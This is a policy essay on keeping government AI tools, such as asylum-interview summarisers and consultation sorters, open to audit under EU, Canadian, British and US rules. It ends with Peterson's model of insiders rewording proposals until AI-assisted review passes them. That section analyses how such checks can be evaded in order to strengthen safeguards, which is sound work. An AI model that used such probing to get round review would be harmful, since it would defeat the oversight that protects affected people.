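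The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, more than three months after the deadline in the Act. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) gives an example of an exempt tool, which organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission wants the exceptions interpreted narrowly. A tool does not qualify if it belongs to a larger system whose combined output materially influences a decision about an individual.

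On this reading, an asylum summariser is probably still high-risk because, unlike a CV search, it does not show the applicant's own words. But the guidelines are a draft, and a court could disagree.

The exception also doesn't cover systems that profile people, which roughly means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically. A tool that scored an applicant's credibility would almost certainly count as profiling, but one that only shortened the applicant's account might not.

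The supplier is the first to judge whether its tool is exempt. If it decides that the tool is, it must write down its reasons, register the tool in an EU database and show the reasons to a national authority on request. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement. The European Parliament and Council kept it in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, because they considered it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But they shortened the database entries, which no longer have to include a summary of why the supplier considers the tool exempt.

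Entries for asylum and migration systems go into a part of the database that the public cannot see. A lawyer in Lisbon could not look up the summariser her client's caseworker used, and if the tool were exempt, the high-risk rules would not require the office to tell her client about it. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can however go through the national regulator to obtain documents kept under the Act. For an exempt tool, there may be little to obtain apart from the supplier's explanation of why it is exempt.

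### Systems already in use in the EU

The AI Act contains a transitional exemption, a clause that spares systems already in use from a new rule, either for a time or until someone changes them. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legislators explained that the technical standards and some national regulators were not ready. That is a fair reason for a delay, since suppliers can hardly follow unfinished standards.

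Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market or in use on the starting date doesn't have to comply unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Private companies can rely on this indefinitely, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The table shows how this would work for the Lisbon office, assuming its summariser is high-risk.

| What happens | When the high-risk duties apply |
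|---|---|
| The office starts using a newly released summariser in January 2028 | Immediately |
| The office started using it in November 2027 | By 2 August 2030 |
| The office started using it in November 2027, and the supplier significantly changes the design in 2028 | From the change |
| The office starts using it in 2029, but the supplier first sold the same model of the tool in 2027 | By 2 August 2030 |

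The last row follows from the Omnibus's preamble, which ties the exemption to when the first unit of the same type and model reached the market. An office could therefore install a tool more than a year after the duties begin without having to comply right away. The Omnibus left the 2030 deadline unchanged but gave suppliers 16 more months to launch tools that qualify for the exemption.

The test of a significant design change is hard to apply to a language model that runs on the supplier's computers. If the supplier replaces the model, the summaries may leave out different things even though the caseworker's screen looks the same. Article 111 does not define a significant change, and a supplier has a reason to call a new model maintenance. The clause could also discourage repairs, because a redesign that reduced omissions might bring the full duties forward by two years.

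The delay also makes later audits harder. An office that introduces a summariser in November 2027 will have used it for almost three years by the deadline, and an auditor may then find no comparison sample.

### Canada's rule for administrative decisions

In Canada, the Treasury Board Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* instead covers any system, tool or statistical model that federal departments use to make an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. An administrative decision is roughly one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Departments must assess the system's likely effects, check its quality, report publicly and give people a way to challenge decisions.

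Unlike the EU's rules, the directive has no exception for preparatory work. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a decision is partly automated if the officer making it sees a summary generated by the system. The guide's examples include summarising a client's information so that an officer can judge their eligibility for a programme. The directive would therefore cover a Canadian version of the Home Office's tool, even if officers read every transcript.

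The guide excludes some simpler tools, such as software that checks whether a form is complete or that forwards an email because it contains a certain keyword. It includes software that sorts applications by complexity using criteria the machine has defined. DWP's letter scanner would fall somewhere between these examples, because it forwards letters but uses a model to judge which writers may be at risk.

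The guide also places AI that supports policy decisions outside the directive, though it suggests that departments follow the directive anyway. The directive therefore doesn't cover the pipeline that sorted responses to the AI strategy consultation. This exclusion makes sense for appeals, because nobody gains or loses a benefit when a pipeline files one teacher's response under the wrong heading. But if a pipeline misses an objection shared by thousands of people, the resulting policy may affect them all, and none of them will receive a decision they can appeal.

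Pilots need an assessment if their results contribute to decisions about real people, so a department can't wait until the trial is over to do one. It can still test a tool freely on sample data.

Canada has a transitional exemption too. The directive covers systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and older ones only if the department significantly modifies them. The guide explains what counts as a significant modification better than the EU's law does. Upgrading what a system can analyse counts, and so does using it for new groups of clients or for a different service. Security patches don't count, and neither does retraining a model if its abilities stay much the same.

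The rule about different services addresses a problem that many approval procedures miss. If the housing department belonged to Canada's federal government, using a summariser approved for repair complaints on eviction appeals would require an updated assessment. But this would depend on the official recognising that he had changed the system, and he might not, since he had only pasted in a different kind of letter.

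The directive is government policy rather than an act of parliament. It doesn't cover the tax agency, the armed forces or national security systems, though the guide advises departments to apply as much of it to those systems as they safely can. A department that can't meet a requirement can ask an internal government board for an exception.

### What Canada's register includes and omits

In November 2025 the Canadian government published a register of AI used across the federal administration. Unlike the directive, it includes tools that have nothing to do with decisions about individuals. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 institutions. They counted the answers in fields such as developer and main users, then coded the descriptions for information about data, procedures and staff judgement.

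The register is good evidence of how much government AI is internal. About 86% of the 409 systems, or roughly 350, were designed for government employees. An auditor who looked only at AI that deals directly with the public would miss most of these systems. Many were workflow tools, such as chatbots for service desks and software for legal research, drafting or summarising, though the researchers did not count these separately. Departments were using 39% of the 409 systems and developing another 44%.

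An auditor can learn from the list that a system exists, but often not much else. Almost a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used. Few explained what training staff received, and many described classifying or summarising without mentioning that the tool could be wrong. To help officers decide whether employers may hire temporary foreign workers, one system highlights the "essential details" of an application. An auditor would want to know who decided which details are essential, and whether officers still read the rest.

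The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool is a more serious case. It ranks possible matches and flags travellers for security checks, using 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Yet its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags, so an outsider can't tell whether an officer may ignore a flag or whether it automatically leads to a search.

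Das and colleagues also searched for Chinook, a tool that immigration officers use to process visa and permit applications. They did not find it by name, but acknowledge that it may appear under another description. The immigration department has maintained that Chinook contains no AI, which could explain its absence from an AI register. A person refused a visa would probably care more about what the officer saw on the screen than about whether the software counted as AI.

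The researchers conclude that the register risks making accountability a performance, because people can see the systems but can't contest them. That is a little harsh on a first edition that discloses hundreds of tools nobody outside government could have listed before. A short public entry also has no room for a training manual. The researchers studied only what departments had written, not how they used the systems, so an office with a poor entry may still supervise its tool well. But the missing details matter if no other document supplies them. Das and colleagues cite a separate count of 303 automated tools, of which only 4% had a publicly available government assessment, though some may not have needed one.

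### Registration in Britain and rules in the United States

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard sets out what departments must publish in the national algorithm register. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024. It applies to tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence a decision with public effects. This wording is broad enough to cover preparatory tools, and departments have registered several, including Consult, Redbox and DWP's letter scanner. Local councils don't have to take part, but Newcastle did.

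The standard also applies to tools that were in use before it became mandatory, so Britain has no counterpart to the EU's long grace period. But getting departments to comply is difficult. The Home Office used both its asylum tools without registering either, and no law penalises this. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that the register had held only 33 records that January. The standard is also mainly about disclosure, and a department can complete every field while entering "N/A" for the model's version.

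US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, with exceptions for defence and intelligence, but stricter rules apply only to uses considered likely to affect people's rights or safety. The inventory first published in December 2024 had more than 1,700 entries, and agencies placed 227 of them in that category. Ordinary office tools can therefore be listed without having to meet the stricter rules.

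Those rules changed in April 2025, when the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21. It requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and offer people a way to appeal. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect. An agency could argue that a summary is not a principal basis because the official also has the full file. As in the British asylum system, that would depend on whether officials read the file.

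The memorandum gave agencies a year to make their existing high-impact systems comply with its rules or stop using them, unless a senior official granted a waiver. This requirement is much stricter than the EU's exemption, though a later administration can replace a memorandum more easily than the EU can repeal a law.

| Instrument | A tool that summarises asylum interviews | A tool that sorts consultation responses | Tools already in use |
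|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | On the high-risk list, but the supplier may claim an exception | Not on the high-risk list | Public authorities have until August 2030 |
| Canadian directive | Covered | Not covered | Exempt if older than April 2020 and not significantly modified |
| British standard | Covered if it significantly influences decisions | Covered if it significantly influences decisions with public effects | Covered, but entries may be late or missing |
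| US memorandum M-25-21 | Strict duties only if the summary is a principal basis for the decision | Normally listed in the inventory, without the strict duties | One year to comply, unless the agency grants a waiver |

Tools that sort consultation responses get the weakest coverage. The British register may show that a department used one, but none of these instruments would normally require the department to measure how many objections the tool missed.

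### What state auditors have found

State audit offices depend less on legal categories. They can usually examine any part of government work, whether or not a law classes the software as high-risk and however long it has been in use. In their published work on AI, however, they have mostly looked at lists and procedures. The table gives results from the Netherlands Court of Audit, the British National Audit Office (NAO), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO).

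| Audit office and year | What it examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands Court of Audit, 2024 | 433 AI systems reported by 70 government organisations | 5% were in the public algorithm register, and organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half |
| NAO, 2024 | A survey answered by 87 public bodies | 37% had put AI into use, and 21% had a strategy for it |
| ANAO, 2025 | AI at the tax office, which had 43 models in use in May 2024 | About three-quarters of the models had no completed data ethics assessment |
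| GAO, 2025 | AI inventories at 11 agencies | Uses of generative AI rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024 |

These figures are not directly comparable because the Australian models were already in use, while many of the Dutch systems were still experiments, for which a missing register entry matters less. Some of the figures are also dated. The NAO collected its answers in 2023, before most departments had the AI assistants now built into their office software.

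But the pattern resembles the one in New South Wales, where agencies were better at keeping registers than at recording formal assessments. Offices start using systems faster than they document them. In an earlier review, published in December 2023, the GAO also found that 15 out of 20 agencies had incomplete or inaccurate data in their inventories. An auditor who relies on such an inventory may miss the tools that most need examining.

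Auditors can't be sure how well a tool works just by checking whether an assessment was completed, so they have to examine individual systems. The Netherlands Court of Audit did so in 2022, when it tested nine government algorithms against a set of basic requirements. Six failed, some because the organisation had too little control over how the algorithm performed and others because of weak security or a risk of bias. A survey of the same organisations might well have missed these problems and found only that all nine algorithms had an owner and a policy.

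None of the four reports in the table measured how often AI summaries leave out something important. Measuring that would cost far more than sending a questionnaire. Even with the results, most audit offices can only recommend changes. A parliament may press a department to accept the recommendations, but auditors generally can't order the department to stop using a tool.

### Two requests for information

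People outside government can also ask for records. Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers recorded information held by public authorities, regardless of what role the software plays or how long an authority has used it, so it reaches preparatory and routine tools that other rules miss. Exemptions limit the Act, and two cases about AI show how differently they can work.

The first began in December 2023, when Tom Elsbury, who runs a business that advises on tax relief for research, asked the tax authority, HMRC, about its use of language models. According to the law firm Linklaters, HMRC at first admitted holding the information but refused to release it, arguing that doing so would make it harder to assess or collect tax. After Elsbury complained to the Information Commissioner, HMRC changed its position and refused to confirm or deny that it held anything. Section 31(3) of the Act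 allows this if the answer itself would harm tax collection. The Commissioner accepted HMRC's argument in November 2024.

Elsbury appealed, and in 2025 the First-tier Tribunal sided with him. He had pointed out that HMRC's letters contained American spellings and dashes typical of AI, though this is weak evidence because people use both. Section 31(3) requires weighing the possible harm of answering against the public interest in an answer. The tribunal found errors of law in the Commissioner's decision and found Elsbury's arguments for openness more persuasive. It held that HMRC had not been transparent enough to allow a public debate about whether it used AI on claims for the relief.

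In the second case, the Home Office, which had already acknowledged its asylum tools, refused a request for information about how it had evaluated the pilots. In June 2026 the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) upheld the refusal on two grounds. Section 35(1)(a) protects information about the formulation or development of government policy, and section 41(1) protects information that someone else gave the department in confidence.

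These grounds differ from the one in the tax case. To use section 35, a department doesn't have to show that disclosure would cause harm, but it must still weigh the public interest. Section 41 has no separate public interest test. It applies if someone could successfully sue for breach of confidence over the disclosure, though a court deciding this would itself consider whether the public interest justified disclosure.

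The two outcomes are compatible, because Elsbury's case was about whether HMRC would confirm that it held information on its use of AI, while the other requester wanted evidence about tools already known to exist. Neither decision binds later cases, and the Home Office requester could appeal to the same tribunal that overruled the Commissioner in Elsbury's case. Both requests suggest that a determined person has a better chance of finding out that an office uses AI than of learning how well it works. Even finding out about its use can take a long time. Elsbury waited 11 months for the Commissioner's decision and then had to go to a tribunal, and an office could delete the relevant prompts and outputs in that time.

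The Commissioner's decision came six weeks after the summarisation tool went live. That timing does not make the decision wrong, because freedom of information cases normally depend on the circumstances when the authority handled the request. But the policy exemption should become harder to defend as a tool becomes routine, since officials need less protection for their discussions once they have settled the policy. The Home Office could reply that it is still developing both the tools and the policy. Confidentiality may last longer, because an office that received test results from a supplier in confidence may be able to withhold them for as long as it uses the tool.

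## What would keep routine AI open to audit, and at what cost?

An office can keep its AI open to audit even if no law requires it. Mostly, it has to keep the evidence it now discards and pay a few people to examine it. Government offices have tried most of the necessary measures, but seldom several at once.

### Records that let someone retrace a summary

A summary is easier to check if every sentence links to the passage behind it. Consult lets officials open the responses filed under a theme, and the Home Office's policy search tool gives references to country reports. The Home Office left such links out of its asylum summaries during the pilot, but its evaluation noted that the department could revisit the decision. Beth Simone Noveck, who helps train public servants to use AI in consultations, argues in *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy) that governments should be able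 to trace any AI synthesis back to what people said.

The asylum applicant described two police searches, one in March and one in May. If his summary mentions only the March search, its links will lead only to that part of the transcript. The software could also shade every part of the transcript that the summary doesn't use. This would make the May search easier to spot, but in a 50-page transcript it would also shade a lot of unimportant detail. Somebody also has to test the links, because a model that misreads a passage can just as easily cite the wrong one.

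An office should also store each summary with its draft, any edits, and the instructions, settings and exact model version used. An auditor could then tell whether the model, a template or an official dropped the May search. The Incubator for AI has done part of this by publishing Consult's code.

Storage costs very little. As plain text, 70,000 transcripts of 50 pages each would take up roughly ten gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap phone. The risk to privacy is more serious, especially when councils record conversations in people's homes. A council could limit this risk by deleting most recordings on schedule and keeping a small random selection until the deadline for complaints has passed.

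### The price of a permanent comparison sample

Links and logs help an auditor investigate a particular summary. To learn how often summaries leave out something important, somebody has to read a random sample of transcripts. The Home Office and the Department for Transport both had people work without AI output during tests, but neither has announced a permanent sample.

The asylum pilot provides enough information to estimate the cost. Reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without a summary and 23 minutes less with one. Suppose the tool summarises 70,000 transcripts and people read 5% of them in full:

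Time saved: 70,000 × 23 minutes ≈ 26,800 hours

Time spent reading: 3,500 × 72 minutes = 4,200 hours

Share of the saving: 4,200 / 26,800 ≈ 16%

The case count is an outside estimate by Illingworth and covers four months. Over that period, 4,200 hours is the work of about seven full-time employees.

The 16% depends on the tool saving 23 minutes per case, but not on the number of cases, since the time saved and the time spent reading grow in proportion. If the tool saves only 12 minutes per case in live use, reading 5% of transcripts will take up 30% of the time saved. The Home Office said it would need a larger sample, and the full costs of deployment, to judge whether the tool was good value for money.

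| Share of transcripts people read in full | Number | Hours | Share of the time saved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3% (the number of summaries specialists checked) | 203 | 244 | 1% |
| 1% | 700 | 840 | 3% |
| 5% | 3,500 | 4,200 | 16% |
| 10% | 7,000 | 8,400 | 31% |

The number of readings needed depends on what the office wants to know. With 700, it could estimate the overall failure rate to within about three percentage points. With 3,500, it would almost certainly find a fault that affects one case in a thousand.

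A reader in the sample should list the main facts before seeing the summary and then compare the two, which would take somewhat longer than 72 minutes. The Home Office might object that the sample check would duplicate work, because Norris told Parliament that decision-makers must already read all the evidence in a claim, but a caseworker who starts with the summary isn't an independent check on it.

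A less time-consuming design would hide the summary from the caseworker in a random 5% of cases. The Home Office would lose only the 23 minutes the tool saves in each of those cases, or about 1,340 hours in total, 5% of the saving. The tool would still write a summary, and a specialist could later compare it with the caseworker's notes. The Home Office could also compare decisions made with and without the tool, as it did in the pilot. The specialists' work would take additional time, and some notes would be too brief to reveal everything the summary left out, but a group of caseworkers would stay in practice at working from the transcript alone.

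### Letting people check how a tool represents them

For a consultation, an office can publish the submissions beside the summary, as Canada's industry department did. This costs the office little and lets outsiders ask questions that officials didn't think of. But people who write about a disability benefit, for example, may describe their health in detail, and removing their names won't always hide who they are. In such cases, an office could instead give a few independent researchers access under strict conditions.

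An asylum ministry can't publish interviews, but it can show each applicant the summary of his own, and he is the person most likely to notice that the May search is missing. Greater Cambridge already lets residents correct the AI summary of their comment before they submit it. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes a similar approach for public meetings. People record small-group discussions on their phones, and software from a Dutch company, Dembrane, transcribes them and identifies themes while everyone is still in the room, so participants can challenge its interpretation. The company claims almost 3,000 projects in two years, but the blog post doesn't report how many mistakes participants corrected.

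Asylum applicants can already correct the record of their interview, so the Home Office could send them the summary with it. It would have to pay for translation and allow time for replies. Officials might worry that applicants would use corrections to improve their story, but they could check any correction against the transcript.

Such a right works only for people who respond. Someone who has no lawyer, or who is afraid of the authorities, may leave a bad summary uncorrected. The office would still need to check a random sample, and shouldn't treat a lack of corrections as proof of accuracy.

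### Approval with an expiry date

Offices tend to approve a tool once and reconsider it only if somebody proves that it does harm. If approval expired after, say, two years, the office would have to prove that the tool still worked. The Home Office recommended a full evaluation of its asylum tools after deployment, but caseworkers can keep using them even if nobody does the evaluation. With an expiry date, the Home Office would have to finish the evaluation or switch the tools off.

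The one-year deadline that the White House set in 2025 for existing high-impact AI worked somewhat like an approval that ends by default every few years, but it applied only once. The Finnish organisation that reviews its AI every year comes closer to regular renewal, though its review is not quite an approval that ends by default either. Before renewing such an approval, an office could require the latest results from its comparison sample, a list of new uses and a record of every model change.

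An expiry date is only credible if the office can manage without the tool for a while, which requires people who can do the work by hand. Suppose the council that replaced eight readers of home care complaints had kept two of them. At £40,000 each, they would cost £80,000 a year, or 27% of the £300,000 the tool saves. They could also read the random sample, and train new colleagues if the council had to withdraw the tool. Greater Cambridge keeps some of this skill at a much lower cost, because its planners still analyse comments from people who opt out of AI.

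### Who would do the work?

Each of these measures creates extra work for someone. *Improvising Accountability* (Gagua, 2025) describes what can happen when an organisation hasn't settled who should do it. Ana Gagua, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, spent a year and a half in a Dutch regulatory agency that develops AI to help decide where to send its inspectors. She interviewed 15 people, including data scientists, inspectors and managers, sat in on five meetings about AI systems, and read internal documents such as bias assessments. She followed one older model and one still in development.

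A manager told Gagua that the team had thought the legal department was handling the risk documentation, while the lawyers assumed the team had it. Gagua calls this kind of confusion "responsibility without mandate", in which people are responsible for something that nobody has given them the authority to settle. Data scientists tried to build an explanation tool with SHAP values, which show how much each piece of information raised or lowered a prediction, but then realised that most users didn't understand the values. Another participant said that staff sometimes "had to go with what felt right" because the formal process didn't exist yet.

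Gagua argues that this improvisation is how responsible use of AI happens when rules are missing, and she questions whether more formal procedures are the answer. She thinks staff need help with ethical reasoning as well as compliance tools. She is right that no rulebook could have foreseen every problem these teams faced. But an auditor can't test a decision against a standard that existed only in someone's head, so staff who improvise would at least have to write down what they decided and why.

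Her findings are preliminary and come from one agency, which she chose partly because it was open to research. The agency's systems also predict risks rather than summarise text. Still, the confusion over documentation could undermine any of the measures described here. If the technical team thinks the records office is storing the model versions, and the records office thinks the supplier is, nobody will find out that they are missing until an auditor asks for them. Each duty needs a named person with enough time and authority to carry it out.

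A wider review suggests that formal duties can work but often weaken in use. *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector* (Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues, 2025) analysed 21 studies of how public bodies put AI principles into practice. Where regulation was strong and staff had the necessary skills, audits supported accountability and fairness. In one fragmented organisation, audits made the AI more transparent to outsiders but did not make anyone accountable for it. Impact assessments brought some gains while systems were being designed, but the gains faded later as organisations put documentation before action. In another case, quarterly checks by experts made an employment service fairer. The review is better at explaining why results differ than at showing how often audits succeed, because its studies are few and small, and nine are from Scandinavia.

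### Michael Power and the rituals of auditing

These results fit the accounting scholar Michael Power's argument in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often reassured people without showing much about how well an organisation worked. By then, audits in Britain had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities.

Power argues that an auditor usually can't judge the work itself, such as whether a doctor made a wise decision or a lecturer taught well, so she examines the organisation's own system for controlling quality instead. The organisation then has to produce evidence that such a system exists, so it writes procedures, sets targets and collects signatures. In his account, auditing therefore also changes the organisation into something that an auditor can inspect.

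Power thought audits could go wrong in two ways. Staff may produce paperwork for the auditors and carry on working as before, so that the audit never affects the real work. Or the audit may influence the work too much, as staff concentrate on what auditors can see and neglect the rest. Either way, the organisation passes, and managers and ministers feel reassured. When something goes badly wrong despite the audits, people usually demand more audits.

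Both problems could arise in an asylum office. If the software logged whether caseworkers opened the source links, some would click through them without reading. If every sentence in a summary had to link to a source passage, a supplier might reduce its summaries to lists of simple facts. "Police searched his home in March" is easy to link, but "he grew more confident once the interpreter changed" depends on the whole interview. The Home Office's current checks already have a milder version of this problem, because a summary can't fail on a low relevance score alone.

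Plenty of evidence shows that people adapt to what others measure. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, cites research on public services, including the English health system, in which organisations met targets in ways that defeated the targets' purpose. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) calls policies that multiply without enforcement "governance theatre". It proposes checking incident reports for any trace of the safeguards when an AI system fails, which is a more demanding test than counting policies.

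Power's critique applies most strongly to measures that produce documents about a process, such as a renewal form or a log of approvals. It applies less to a person who reads a transcript and discovers that a search is missing, because she is examining the work itself. But even her reading could become a ritual if all she did was fill in a score sheet. An office could guard against this by asking readers to describe in their own words what each summary left out, and by recording what it changed as a result. If readers found omissions thousands of times and the office never issued new instructions, corrected a case or suspended a tool, Power's critique would apply to their work too.

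His critique is weaker as a reason to do without audits. The alternative is to trust professionals, which can be sensible when they know their work well and answer for it to colleagues. Asylum caseworkers are not in that position, since many leave within a year, and a language model can't answer for its work at all.

### Could a later government exploit the rules?

Peterson, who teaches at the University of Poitiers, worries instead that officials could learn from a well-run system of checks how to get harmful decisions past it.

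If a new government wanted to use a traditional inspection agency against its political opponents, it would have to persuade many inspectors to apply the rules selectively, and any of them could refuse or talk to a journalist. If a language model checked each proposed inspection against fixed criteria instead, the minister's staff could reword a proposal until it passed and reuse the wording in hundreds of cases, each with a complete and apparently lawful file.

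Peterson's model has three stages. First, a country sets up safeguards, such as access controls and appeal bodies, which take years to build. Then, under pressure to save time and money, its institutions choose how many decisions to send through AI-assisted review and how far to codify that review by making its criteria standardised and repeatable. Finally, a new government inherits the system. A democratic government uses it for the public good, while an autocratic one tries to escape the limits on its power.

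An autocrat in the model can break the rules openly or search for harmful actions in the grey area between lawful and unlawful. Review either passes an action or flags it, and Peterson calls the boundary between the two the "alignment surface". The chance that the search succeeds is

p = 1 − exp(−(μ₀ + η × x × s))

Here x is the share of decisions that go through AI-assisted review, and s is the degree of codification, from 0 to 1. The risk that exists without such a system is μ₀, and η is how easily insiders can probe the system. Better safeguards reduce both μ₀ and η.

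The threshold is the scale at which this risk reaches a level the country considers unacceptable. Suppose that level is 20%, with μ₀ at 0 and η at 1 (all invented numbers). The country could then send about 45% of its decisions through a half-codified system, but only 22% through a fully codified one. Safeguards that halved η would double both limits. Although Peterson writes of institutions crossing a threshold, the risk in the formula rises gradually, so somebody has to choose where to set the threshold.

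His codification result covers the two kinds of abuse together. Early codification makes open abuse much easier to detect, but each further step adds less deterrence, while the criteria keep getting easier to learn. The table works through an example from Peterson's appendix with invented numbers, with half of all decisions going through AI-assisted review. All the percentages apply only if an autocrat has already taken power.

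| Codification | Chance that open abuse succeeds | Chance that hidden abuse succeeds | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 29% | 12% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 22% | 31% |
| 0.75 | 4% | 31% | 34% |
| 1 | 1% | 39% | 40% |

Total risk falls until codification reaches about 0.5, then rises. But with these numbers, even a fully codified system is half as risky as one with no codification, so the result gives little reason to abolish written criteria.

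In the model, expansion is hard to reverse for much the same reason that the council kept its home care tool. A budget crisis pushes a government to send more cases through AI-assisted review. It has too few officials to judge all the doubtful ones individually, so it codifies more of the review. After the crisis, a democratic government inherits the enlarged system, which other services now depend on. It wants to keep the audit trail but make the criteria harder to exploit. It will stop making changes once the next one is no longer worthwhile, and the risk may still be above the threshold at that point.

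### Testing Peterson's assumptions

Peterson's model is theoretical. He presents no data and doesn't document a government that has exploited AI-assisted review in this way. His results also follow from assumptions that may not hold. For instance, he assumes that codification leaves the grey area roughly as large as before, but clearer criteria might settle questions that were once arguable and so leave an autocrat a smaller grey area to search. Peterson accepts in an appendix that the danger from further codification can weaken or disappear if the grey area shrinks fast enough.

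He also assumes that insiders learn faster than the people who oversee them. That is plausible, since a minister's staff can try one draft after another while a court sees only the final version. But if the system logged the drafts it flagged, an auditor who found twelve rejected versions of the same proposal would have good evidence of what the staff were trying to do.

The model may understate some risks. It treats openings in different parts of government as separate, but many agencies use the same AI models and tests, so a trick that works in one agency could work in several. It also leaves out the human officials who might refuse an order or leak it.

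Peterson expects the danger to be greatest where AI review controls whether an action goes ahead, and smaller where AI only advises. His argument therefore applies less to consultation tools and asylum summaries, at least as long as officials do more than accept their output. He also acknowledges that people can learn to exploit any standardised procedure, with or without AI.

The theory makes testable predictions. After a change of government, agencies with more AI-assisted review should approve more actions that opponents contest but pass every procedural check. The effect should be strongest where officials get quick feedback on their drafts. Agencies that expanded such systems during a crisis should later reverse only part of the expansion.

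In Peterson's model, better auditability reduces the risk or leaves it unchanged when it is separated from the standardisation that helps insiders. He would therefore keep the audit trail and limit insiders' ability to probe the rules. Governments could restrict how many versions of a proposal officials may submit, have one body evaluate proposals and another carry them out, and make it possible to reverse harmful decisions quickly.

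Most measures for keeping routine AI open to audit fit this advice. Source links and stored model versions help an auditor retrace a result without showing a minister's staff how to get the next one approved. Human readers who describe omissions in their own words are also harder to predict than a fixed score. Renewable approval is more vulnerable, because if a tool has to score 90% on a test the office knows in advance, staff can adjust it until it passes that test and little else. An independent body could prevent this by drawing a new random sample of the tool's existing summaries for each renewal.

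Peterson's argument does not justify hiding a tool's instructions from the public, because he is concerned about insiders. A future minister who wanted asylum summaries to leave out certain facts could ask officials to change the instructions. If the instructions were unpublished, applicants and their lawyers would not know about the change.
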